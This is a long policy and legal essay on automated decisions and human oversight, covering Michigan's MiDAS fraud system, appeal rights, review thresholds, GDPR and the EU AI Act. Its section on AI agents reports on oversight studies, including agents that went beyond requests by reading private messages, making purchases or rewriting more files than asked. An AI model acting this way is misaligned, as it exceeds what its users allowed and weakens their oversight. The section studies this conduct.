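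The 44% figure shows that many false accusations remained even when a person was involved. It doesn't establish that investigators halved the error rate, because they received different cases, and staff could decide fraud using the same logic trees as the software. The distinction between computer-only cases and those with staff involvement is also unclear. Three months earlier, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) had counted just over 20,000 computer-only cases and about 28,000 with some staff involvement. In a lawsuit, the agency estimated that only 14.8% of its findings might fit the claimants' definition of "auto-adjudication".

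Only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, ended in an appeal. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes two people who challenged the findings against them. Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund, then declared the finding void three months later. The agency sent Teddy Broe's notices to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended, so he missed them, and it first rejected his appeal as late. It eventually repaid both men.

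In April 2015 claimants sued state officials, and in August the agency switched off automated fraud decisions. The shutdown protected future claimants but did not help people who already had a fraud finding against them. Those findings had to be corrected separately, and examiners overturned every one that was based on a failure to reply. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million.

Compensation for other losses took much longer. A federal judge refused to let claimants sue as one class because the system's faults had affected them differently. Some, for example, had never received a notice, while others had received a confusing one. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained in that case, and they lost against two agency supervisors in the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023). In a separate class action in the state courts, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claims for damages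 in 2022, and a court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

### Who appeals

Huq thinks a right to appeal to a human will mostly help people who are good at appealing. Money, education and confidence influence who files an appeal, and there is no reason to expect that those who file have the best cases. People whom the system judged correctly can appeal too, and reviewers cannot easily tell which appeals are justified. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq applies this to the exam grades that schools and exam boards calculated in 2020. Wealthier families would be more likely to challenge grades that were too low, and nobody would challenge grades that were too high. Appeals could therefore make the results more unequal than the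 algorithm had.

Suppose the benefits agency automatically refuses everyone flagged at threshold A. Half of the 9,800 wrongly refused claimants have someone to help them, and 40% of that half appeal. Only 10% of the other half appeal. If reviewers clear 60% of these appellants, 3,724 people with help remain wrongly refused, and 4,606 without help, which is 24% more. Both groups are still better off than they would be without appeals. Huq's argument is strongest where one person's gain is another's loss, as with university places, and weaker for benefits that the agency can pay to everyone who qualifies.

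Cook County's records support Huq's prediction about who appeals. Liu finds that if one home's assessed value is about 2.7 times another's, its owner is 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal and, having appealed, 23 points more likely to get a reduction. Owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents appeal less and hire professional help less often, although those who do appeal get slightly larger reductions. Yet the new model's benefit for cheaper homes was almost exactly the same before and after appeals. Appeals lowered values by only 1.2% on average, so unequal use of them had little effect overall.

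One reply to Huq is to review every adverse decision automatically, so that nobody has to ask. Michigan's re-examination did this belatedly, and reversed about 70% of the findings that people had never appealed. Silence was clearly no sign that the accusation was right. (The often-quoted error rate of 92% comes from appeals. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed.)

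Another is to help people appeal. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that knowing the reason for a decision is different from having the evidence to challenge it. It counts disputes over algorithmic decisions and finds that people without access to evidence won 1 of 11, while people with partial access won 56 of 58 resolved cases in fields where no legal immunity protected the other side. It doesn't claim that access caused the success, and people with stronger cases may have found it easier to get evidence. It proposes letting people rerun a decision with changed inputs. The claimant with the late-filing employer could enter the correct March wages, see the flag disappear and attach the result to an appeal.

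Appeals can also expose faults in the design, as Huq accepts. Michigan had early warning signs. The state recorded over 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, more than five times the yearly average, and by July 2015 legal advocates were calling the pattern "robo-fraud", according to Michigan Public (2015). FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The agency kept the system running for another four months. This supports Huq's worry that case-by-case correction can let a bad system survive, although the people who brought the lawsuit were also claimants with individual grievances. The benefits agency could do better by recording the reason for every successful appeal. If 30 of them involve late filing, it can search all its refusals for one-month gaps and reopen those claims, whether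 or not the claimants appealed.

Huq also objects that when the law lists in advance which facts matter, a person's own story can't change the result, and that if the system lacks a relevant fact, the remedy is better data. This doesn't answer the late-filing case, because the claimant is correcting a fact the law already counts, what they earned in March, rather than offering a new kind of reason. Better data would be the best remedy if somebody could collect it, but until then a phone call is the only way to find out what the claimant earned.

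### Combining a threshold with review

The benefits agency can use both kinds of control, and the useful question is how much each adds. Suppose reviewers clear 60% of wrong flags but also 20% of correct ones. Using the earlier costs of €600 for a wrong refusal, €760 for a missed irregular claim and €20 for a review, the options compare as follows:

| | Honest claims refused | Irregular claims paid | Total cost |
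|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every claim | 0 | 2,000 | €1.52 million |
| Threshold A, no review | 9,800 | 400 | €6.18 million |
| Threshold A with review | 3,920 | 720 | €3.13 million |
| Threshold B, no review | 1,960 | 1,000 | €1.94 million |
| Threshold B with review | 784 | 1,200 | €1.44 million |

Moving the threshold from A to B prevents more wrong refusals than 5,700 hours of review at A, and costs almost nothing. Review at B still saves about €494,000 after its own cost is subtracted. Only threshold B combined with review does better than switching the model off and paying every claim, and the difference is just €78,000.

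The drawback is more missed claims, 1,200 compared with 720 at A with review. Someone could reasonably prefer A if they think a missed claim does more than about €4,300 of harm, well above the €760 figure.

The best threshold depends on the reviewers. If they never made a mistake, A would be better, because its extra flags would lead only to cheap checks. With the costs above, A overtakes B only when reviewers clear about 94% of wrong flags and none of the correct ones, which is far better than most of the people in the experiments managed. An agency that sets a low threshold because "a human will check" is relying on a performance it should measure first. (The calculation assumes that reviewers do equally well at both thresholds. The honest claims that B flags look more suspicious, so reviewers might clear fewer of them, but they would also have more time for each.)

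### Whether reviewers' knowledge belongs in the model

Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* that if cues are systematic enough to guide human reviewers, designers can and should build them into the model, which will then apply them consistently. Santoro imagines a counter-terrorism system that looks for suspicious vehicles. A white van means nothing by itself, so officers also consider how, where and when it is being driven, and the model could take these cues into account too. Santoro thinks people should set the system's limits and monitor its results, but that late intervention is often too slow and inconsistent to be a reliable safeguard.

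Santoro is right about common, recorded cues. Suppose late filing causes 600 of the 1,960 wrong flags at threshold B. Each wrong flag costs €20 to review and has a 40% chance of leading to a €600 loss, so its average cost is €260. Late filing then costs €156,000 a year, which would pay for a good deal of engineering. A problem that affects five claimants a year costs only €1,300, so the agency should leave it to reviewers.

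The argument fails when the cue isn't in the data, as with a late filing that reviewers discover only by calling the employer. The agency could start collecting filing dates, but it can't collect data on every accident that might happen to a claimant. Some cues also stop working once people learn that a system uses them. For example, a driver can change route. Prejudice also guides reviewers in part, as it seems to have guided the less accurate bail judges, and a model built on their habits would apply those habits to everyone.

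MiDAS further complicates the argument because its designers treated the staff's reluctance to find fraud as an inconsistency to remove, when it may have reflected real doubt about whether claimants meant to deceive anyone. Santoro could fairly answer that this was bad design and that a good design would have left judgments about intent to people, but that design would have to include individual control.

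In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Zerilli and colleagues ask when an organisation should use an algorithmic tool at all, given that human reviewers are prone to automation bias and similar weaknesses. They conclude that, with some exceptions, nobody should use such a tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly "better than human" in the relevant domain or subdomain. They consider pairing a highly proficient tool with people in complementary roles the most promising remedy.

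By this standard, Michigan should never have let MiDAS decide who had committed fraud. Because the standard applies to each subdomain separately, the benefits agency can use its model to choose which claims to check but not to refuse claims. The rule may be too strict if it covers advice as well as decisions, because people in the pooled experiments who were better than the AI at a task often did better still with its help.

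### AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, sending emails or deleting files. Its user can approve each action, which is individual control applied to actions instead of claimants, or limit in advance what the agent may do, which is systemic control.

Approving each action quickly becomes a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so this doesn't prove carelessness. A test that Anthropic ran is more revealing. According to the software vendor Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users reject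 39% of the agent's plans, however, so they do seem to engage when they face one decision about the whole task. (They may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous.)

Approval prompts often give users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may show the command that starts a script but not what the script will delete.

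Limits set in advance still work when the user is tired. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stops even actions the user never thought about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several coding agents that combine sandboxing with user approval, acting freely inside the sandbox and asking only before crossing its boundary.

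But people given the chance to set limits may not use it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. A second saw only the actions that an AI reviewer referred to them. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

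| | Approve every action | AI reviewer first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the system asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules did worst because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions to individual control, and then mostly said yes. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable than one based entirely on random assignment.

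Firm limits can fail too. Yan also built a program that used a language model to sort tools into categories, so that a "never" rule could block a whole category. It failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked, and a rule can miss a mislabeled tool every time the agent uses it. Even correct limits miss some problems. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe agents that did more than asked without exceeding their permissions. For example, a limit on which folders an agent can edit will not stop it from rewriting ten files in a permitted folder when the user wanted one changed.

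### Dividing the work

For agents, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The system then forbids some actions, allows others and asks a person about the rest. The same approach works for the benefits agency if it also considers how many cases there are and whether the deciding fact is on record:

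| Situation | Best control | At the benefits agency | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same error recurs, and the data reveals it | Change the system, then reopen old cases | Stop flagging recorded late filings | Block a command that keeps deleting the wrong folder |
| The deciding fact is not on record | A person finds it out first | Ring the employer | Ask the user which draft is final |
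| The action is hard to reverse, and cases are few | A person approves each one | Review every proposed refusal | Confirm each payment |
| The action is hard to reverse, and there are too many cases to review properly | Narrow what the system may do | Raise the threshold | Forbid permanent deletion |
| The action is easy to reverse | Let it run, keep records, check a sample | Send appointment times | Edit files that have saved earlier versions |

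Organisations are most likely to go wrong on the fourth row, because adding a quick approval looks safer than taking a power away from the system. The control in the fifth row works only if somebody keeps the records. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

Cases can also move between rows. Late filing starts in the second row but moves to the first once the agency collects filing dates, and reviewers can then spend their time on something else.

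## Why a person might be owed a human decision

The argument for individual control so far has been that it corrects mistakes. If a system made so few mistakes that reviewers mostly added new ones, that argument would fail, and good systemic control might be enough on its own.

Suppose the benefits agency builds a far better model. It flags 1,500 claims a year, and the agency automatically refuses them all. Of these, 1,485 are irregular, and the other 15 come from honest people, including one whose employer filed late. The model is therefore right about 99% of the claims it flags. Hardly any reviewers in the experiments were that accurate, so it isn't obvious that the agency should have a person review these claims.

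Huq examines why people like these 15 might have a right to a human decision, meaning one that a person makes after the machine has classified them. Huq concludes that none of the reasons supports a general right, but some of the replies to those reasons are much stronger than others.

### Accuracy

The simplest claim is that everyone has a right to a correct decision. Huq answers that the US Supreme Court has avoided recognising such a right, even in death penalty cases. Courts ask instead whether a procedure keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all cases, and adding people can raise that risk. In two studies Huq cites, probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate.

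Insisting on human decisions can also harm third parties. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a model that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer defective pipes.

Another of Huq's examples, federal sentencing, is weaker. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial gaps grew too. That is worrying, but it doesn't show that sentences became less accurate, because people disagree about what a correct sentence is.

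The reply on accuracy seems right when someone has shown that the machine is more accurate than a person. It doesn't support using a system like MiDAS, which was wrong about most of the people it accused.

### Being heard

An honest claimant may know something that the agency's data doesn't show, so the case for letting them give evidence is strong, despite Huq's doubts about appeals. It's less clear that a human has to consider that evidence. A program could request a payslip, process it and reassess the claim within seconds. For someone who only needs to correct the March wages, that might be better than waiting weeks for a reviewer, provided the program can handle evidence its designers didn't expect.

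Some people also value having a say even if it changes nothing. Huq doubts that having a say carries much weight in law, since most criminal defendants speak through a lawyer, and those who represent themselves must follow strict rules. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people who feel an official has treated them fairly are more willing to obey the law later, though other researchers have challenged the evidence. Even if Tyler is right, that gives the state a reason to listen without establishing that the claimant has a right to be heard.

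### Receiving reasons

Giving someone reasons for a decision shows respect and helps them contest it. Huq points out that governments often act without giving reasons. The Supreme Court turns down most appeals without explanation, and trial judges rule on objections with a single word. Huq adds that automated decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they chose the data and the objective.

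Neither point would satisfy the claimant whose employer filed late. When the Supreme Court declines a case, a lower court has usually already explained its decision. The designers' reasons explain why the agency looks at income gaps, not why it thinks this claimant hid money. But software can give a specific reason, such as "your March income does not match the tax record," as easily as a person can, and a person's stated reason may not be the real one. So this argument supports a right to specific reasons, whether a person or software makes the decision.

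### Being treated as an individual

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) defends a more demanding idea called individual justice. It requires the decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A model trained on old claims can only generalise from them, so Binns concludes that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice.

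Individual justice is easy to confuse with "individual fairness", a machine learning term for treating similar people similarly. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two ideas contradict each other. To treat similar people similarly, a designer must decide in advance which similarities count, whereas individual justice leaves that open. For example, a claimant who filled in a form wrongly the week after a parent's funeral may look identical in the agency's records to one who was careless. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, raises a similar concern about predictive algorithms in courts, because the algorithms rely on patterns in a population but courts are supposed to examine a particular person.

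Huq replies that generalising is often acceptable. Seat belt laws and school vaccination rules rest on population statistics, and few people feel wronged by them. Human officials generalise too, and designers can give a machine facts about the individual.

Huq does distinguish between predicting what someone will do and deciding what they have done, using an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is. A friend believes it because she is looking at it. If the screen turns out not to be blue, the owner was unlucky, but something must have gone wrong with the friend's eyesight. Only the friend's evidence depends on the colour of the screen at that moment. This difference matters for deterrence. If the state punishes people for resembling cheats, staying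 honest doesn't protect them, so they have less reason to be honest.

Huq thinks this can't support a general right, because deterrence is the state's concern and governments mostly use machine learning for predictions. But when the benefits agency refuses a claim, it treats the claimant as having misstated something, which is not really a prediction, and MiDAS went further and found people guilty of fraud. If 99% of similar claims were irregular, the agency has an excellent reason to check this one, but a much weaker reason to conclude that this claimant hid income, since the records would look the same if the employer had filed late. A payslip would show which had happened. The agency therefore owes it to the claimant to get evidence about their own case before accusing them, and at present a person usually has to get that evidence.

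### Dignity

Yuval Shany, a professor of international law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, bases his case on dignity. In *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025), he argues that AI systems can't feel empathy or regard someone as more than a collection of data points, so letting people opt out of automated decisions could be a matter of basic respect.

Huq thinks the opposite may often be true. An overworked official who dislikes a claimant can be far more humiliating than a form on a screen. Users of Woebot, an automated therapist, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and welfare claimants, who face a lot of stigma, might feel the same. Huq suspects the wish for a human decision-maker will come to look like "an aesthetic preference".

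People probably differ on this, which is a reason to let claimants choose. Most earlier studies compared machines with people and found that those affected considered people fairer. The few that compared a machine alone with a person and machine together were inconclusive. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 people who rent homes to holidaymakers, then gave 223 participants scenarios in which a city looks for illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a person working with an AI system was more able and more benevolent than the system alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested they also saw more integrity in the combination. Those who rated ability and integrity higher tended to consider the process fairer. Whether the system used fixed rules or probabilities made no clear difference.

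The participants were reacting to a scenario and had no money at stake. People seem to find human involvement fairer partly because they think it makes the decision-maker more competent, but the experiments with reviewers show that this is often false. An agency could therefore make its refusals feel fairer by adding a reviewer who corrects almost nothing.

### Effects on society

Human decisions are slow and expensive, which limits how often a government can use its power. Robodebt removed that limit. Huq accepts that such a limit could justify keeping people involved in drone strikes. Human decision-makers can also keep the law flexible because they can respond to situations that lawmakers didn't foresee, whereas a typical machine-learning tool needs a fully specified goal. Automation may also give more power to governments and large companies that already have too much.

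Huq takes these concerns seriously but considers an individual right a poor way to address them, because it works only when people use it. That seems correct. If the worry is that the agency will accuse too many people, a legal cap on the number of accusations is more reliable than hoping that enough of the accused object.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq tentatively proposes a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. The proposed right would apply only to decisions suitable for machines. Huq excludes those with too little historical data or nothing sensible to predict, and those that involve moral judgment or questions of cause and effect.

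Huq uses "well-calibrated" to describe a system whose scores match observed frequencies and which also avoids flawed training data, meets common industry standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. Matching frequencies alone would be a very weak requirement, since a model that gave every claim a 2% chance of being irregular would meet it and be useless. Enforcement would mainly involve inspecting the code and auditing how the system behaves in use, instead of rehearing individual cases.

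This would catch problems that no individual patient or claimant can see, such as the hospital algorithm's bias. But the reference to industry standards is a weak point, because the rest of that industry also predicted cost.

The harder question is what the agency can tell the 15 honest claimants when an audit has found nothing wrong with its model. Huq would say that an error doesn't by itself wrong them, just as criminal courts accept that "beyond reasonable doubt" will lead to some wrongful convictions. But a criminal court accepts only the errors that remain after it has heard the defendant, while the agency would be accepting errors it never tried to find.

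The agency's managers might answer that reviews cost too much. Suppose 12 of the 15 honest claimants ask for a review, and so do a tenth of the 1,485 others. About 160 reviews at €20 each would cost €3,200. Perfect reviewers would spare honest claimants €7,200 in losses, which is more than the reviews would cost. But suppose the reviewers clear 60% of the honest claims and 20% of the irregular ones, as in the earlier comparison of thresholds. They would then spare honest claimants about €4,300 in losses and pay about 30 irregular claims, at a cost of €22,600. If total cost were the only test, the agency should refuse all requests for review.

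Most people would probably find that unacceptable, and I think they would be right. Someone who has lost their income and has a payslip proving they qualify has a serious complaint if nobody will look at it, even if the system as a whole is excellent. Careless reviewers get poor results, but that is a reason to make them check payslips rather than to end human review.

The 15 could make other complaints that an audit wouldn't settle. Calibration doesn't determine where the threshold should be, and the agency's figure of €600 for a wrong refusal will be far too low for someone who is evicted because of one. An audit also doesn't pay anybody or reopen a refused claim. Systemic control could make individual control unnecessary for choosing which claims to check and for paying claims that look fine, but it's hard to see how it could do so for refusals and accusations.

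### Better decisions and duties to automate

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees with Huq that people should want better decisions, whether from humans or machines. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Coglianese observes that eBay offers fully automated dispute resolution, and that customers who use it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. Some applicants for government benefits wait years for a hearing and might gladly accept a machine's decision. Coglianese thinks people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions in some areas.

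The eBay comparison has limits, because a dissatisfied buyer can shop elsewhere and a benefit claimant can't. But the point about delay is a good one, since a late payment harms a claimant whether a person or a machine causes it.

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues for a right to an automated decision and a duty to deploy AI where it outperforms people. In some cases the law would prohibit human intervention. Aviation has a similar rule, which lets aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. Lobel objects that debates about AI judge the technology in isolation, and proposes comparing it with people on six points: current performance, how many people it can serve, how well anyone can explain its decisions, how easily others can detect its failures, how fast it can improve, and who is liable for harm. Shany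 similarly notes that patients might claim access to better-than-human AI under the existing right to the highest attainable standard of health.

Requiring the comparison is sensible, and regulators often skip it. A duty to automate makes most sense where everyone agrees on the goal, as with keeping aircraft apart. Such agreement is much rarer in criminal justice. Lobel says the evidence there shows that algorithmic tools reduce overall racial bias, but studies of bail and sentencing tools have had more mixed results.

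The case for automation is also stronger when the machine gives people something. Lobel cites a proposal to clear old criminal records automatically, so that people who qualify don't have to apply. People don't need a human decision to receive what they are entitled to. The benefits agency could likewise owe claimants prompt automatic payment when nothing looks wrong, and consideration by a person before it refuses them.

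### The case that a human right is emerging

Huq asks whether there are good reasons for a right to a human decision. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), argues that countries are coming to accept such a right and that it is well on its way to becoming a universal human right. France restricted decisions based solely on automated profiling in 1978, and EU law later adopted a version of this restriction. China's 2021 data protection law lets people reject some fully automated decisions, and an African Union treaty containing the right came into force in 2023.

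To become a human right, the right to a human decision would have to belong to everyone, be impossible to lose, and impose duties on states. Shany finds that new human rights usually gain acceptance through a moral argument, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. Lawmakers have offered the moral argument and the analysis, citing dignity, arbitrary decisions and the rapid spread of AI. They have not usually claimed broad political support, though Shany expects that to change.

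Governments that endorse "the right to a human decision" may not be agreeing to the same thing. *The right to human decision* (2026) reports that political bodies governing most of the world's population have endorsed some version of it, but distinguishes between contesting a machine's decision before a human reviewer, opting out of machine decisions, and excluding machines from certain decisions. For the benefits agency, the first might mean 160 reviews a year. The second would cost €100,000 if 5% of its 100,000 claimants opted out and each claim took 30 minutes, and €2 million if everyone did. The third would require it to scrap the model.

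Political support can also disappear. In 2023 Shany cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as evidence of the trend, but by November 2025 had called it "now-abandoned". The 2025 paper is more cautious in general. In it, Shany finds that countries have done little to adapt international human rights law to AI, and recommends starting with non-binding principles.

### The freedom to hold back

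An argument about weapons gives a different reason to want a person involved, one that applies even if the machine never makes a mistake. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) considers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, and assumes that they obey the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do.

The laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never require it. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, once saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Shooting him would have been lawful, but Orwell didn't feel like shooting someone who was so visibly a fellow creature. A weapon that attacks every legitimate target it finds would have attacked him. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that if such weapons replace soldiers, force that people now use selectively could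 be used to its legal limit every time.

Shany and Shereshevsky argue that a human decision matters because a person can always choose otherwise, for any reason or none, so neither soldier's fate is settled in advance. They don't rest their case on compassion because, as critics point out, soldiers also act out of anger and cruelty. They accept that their argument could be outweighed if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering. Their claim that the weapons make outcomes predetermined seems overstated, since commanders still choose whether and where to use them.

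Designers could certainly program some restraint. A commander could forbid a drone to fire at anyone who is bathing or unarmed, and that would protect more people than relying on each soldier to show mercy as Orwell did. But nobody would have thought to list Orwell's reason for not shooting, which was that the man was holding up his trousers as he ran. A system built on a language model might recognise an unlisted reason for mercy, though it would then be unclear whether anyone had chosen to be merciful. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that programmed restraint would weaken their argument, but they see few signs that states plan to build it.

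The argument carries over to civilian life only where officials have a similar freedom. An agency has to pay a benefit to a claimant who meets the conditions and normally has to refuse one who doesn't, so a merciful reviewer has little room to act. But agencies can often choose whether to impose a penalty or how hard to pursue a debt. MiDAS ended this kind of restraint in Michigan, where staff had hesitated to find people guilty of fraud.

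Sentencing is a closer match, since the law often sets a maximum and lets the judge go lower. Huq objects that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of it can't support a right. That inference seems hasty, because a prisoner has no right to a pardon but could reasonably object if the state abolished every office that could grant one.

The more serious problem is that people show mercy unevenly. Binns warns that applying human judgment to some cases and not others can create injustice, and the wider gaps between judges after 2005 show how large the differences can be. One compromise is to let a judge or official reduce an automated penalty but never increase it, and to audit who benefits. Prejudice could still affect who gets leniency, but nobody would get a harsher penalty than the rule allows.

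### Before, after and above the loop

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, goes further than Huq in rejecting the existing right. *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) considers the purposes of the right in EU law, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". Adams-Prassl proposes replacing it with legal mechanisms that let people shape and contest automated decisions, with human involvement before, after and above the loop.

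At the benefits agency, claimants' representatives could help decide beforehand what counts as suspicious. Afterwards, a refused claimant could show a payslip to someone who can approve the payment. A regulator could order the agency to suspend the model. Each of these controls works only if the people exercising it have real authority, which Amsterdam's Participation Council lacked.

The proposal is also closer to the old right than it sounds. If a machine refuses a claim and a person hears the appeal, the claimant gets a human decision in Huq's sense.

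## What the law requires at each level

Suppose a company in the EU advertises a warehouse job and receives 2,000 applications. A vendor's software scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A recruiter sees a list of everyone who scored below 50 and presses a button that rejects them all. One rejected applicant has ten years of experience, but the software misread the dates on the CV and counted only one year.

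A job applicant might want a person to read their CV properly, and might also want the company to stop using software that misreads dates. Laws mostly treat these as separate duties, which different organisations may owe. Whether a duty about the system applies usually depends on the system's purpose. A duty about an individual case sometimes applies only if no person made the decision, which gives the company a reason to emphasise the recruiter's involvement, even if it was only a click.

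### The GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. A benefits agency would normally rely on a law, so its claimants may have to look in national legislation for their right to a human reviewer.

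These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. At the system level, the controller must also keep personal data accurate, build data protection into the design, and assess the risks before it starts any extensive profiling that leads to significant decisions. The written assessment is the obvious evidence of compliance at this level. For a single case, the evidence would be a record of who considered the objection, what they looked at and whether they could change the outcome.

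In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay debts. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA kept the weights secret and argued that it only supplied a number, while the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the lender would have to explain the score, and it didn't have the information to do so. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so people are protected even if they never object.

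In its Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling of February 2025, the court considered what such a person can find out. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. One suitable method might be to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Telling the warehouse applicant "with ten years of experience you would have scored 74" would expose the mistake immediately. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

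In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new wording would permit automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even where a person could have made them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, described this as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text in the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced its negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on the final text can start only after the European Parliament agrees its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so Article 22 still has its original wording.

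### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems mainly by their use. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications, scoring people's creditworthiness and evaluating whether they qualify for public benefits. Annex III would cover automatic refusals at the benefits agency, but it is less clear whether it would cover a model that only chooses claims for checking.

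The Act calls a system's developer its provider. The main duties are as follows, with examples of evidence that could show compliance:

| Article | Who owes it | Duty | Level | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test against measures chosen beforehand | Systemic | Dated risk records and test results |
| 10 | Provider | Use relevant, representative data with as few errors as possible, and examine it for bias | Systemic | Records of sources, labels and cleaning |
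| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Systemic, but it makes individual control possible | A working override, tested with users |
| 15 | Provider | Reach a suitable level of accuracy and security, and declare the accuracy | Systemic | Test reports and instructions for use |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint competent overseers with authority, monitor the system, suspend it if it seems dangerous, and tell people about its use | Both | Training records, logs and notices |
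| 27 | Public bodies and some companies | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | Systemic | The assessment, and notice of it to the regulator |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role in a significant decision and the decision's main elements | Individual | The explanation sent |

Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the system when they should. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. None of these articles expressly requires anyone to measure how many of the system's mistakes overseers catch. A provider could show an accurate model and a working override button, and a deployer could show training certificates, without either knowing whether review corrects any mistakes. A demanding regulator might ask for that measurement as part of risk management under Article 9,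 and the experiments with reviewers suggest that regulators should.

Article 27 covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The benefits agency would have to describe its human oversight and complaints arrangements in an assessment, but a private warehouse company would usually not have to do one.

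Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it covers any significant decision that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even when a recruiter clicks to confirm it. But it is weaker in that it gives the applicant only a right to an explanation, not a right to have someone reconsider the decision.

### When the AI Act applies

Most of these duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates:

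| Duties | Date |
|---|---|
| Articles 9, 10, 14, 15, 26 and 27, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
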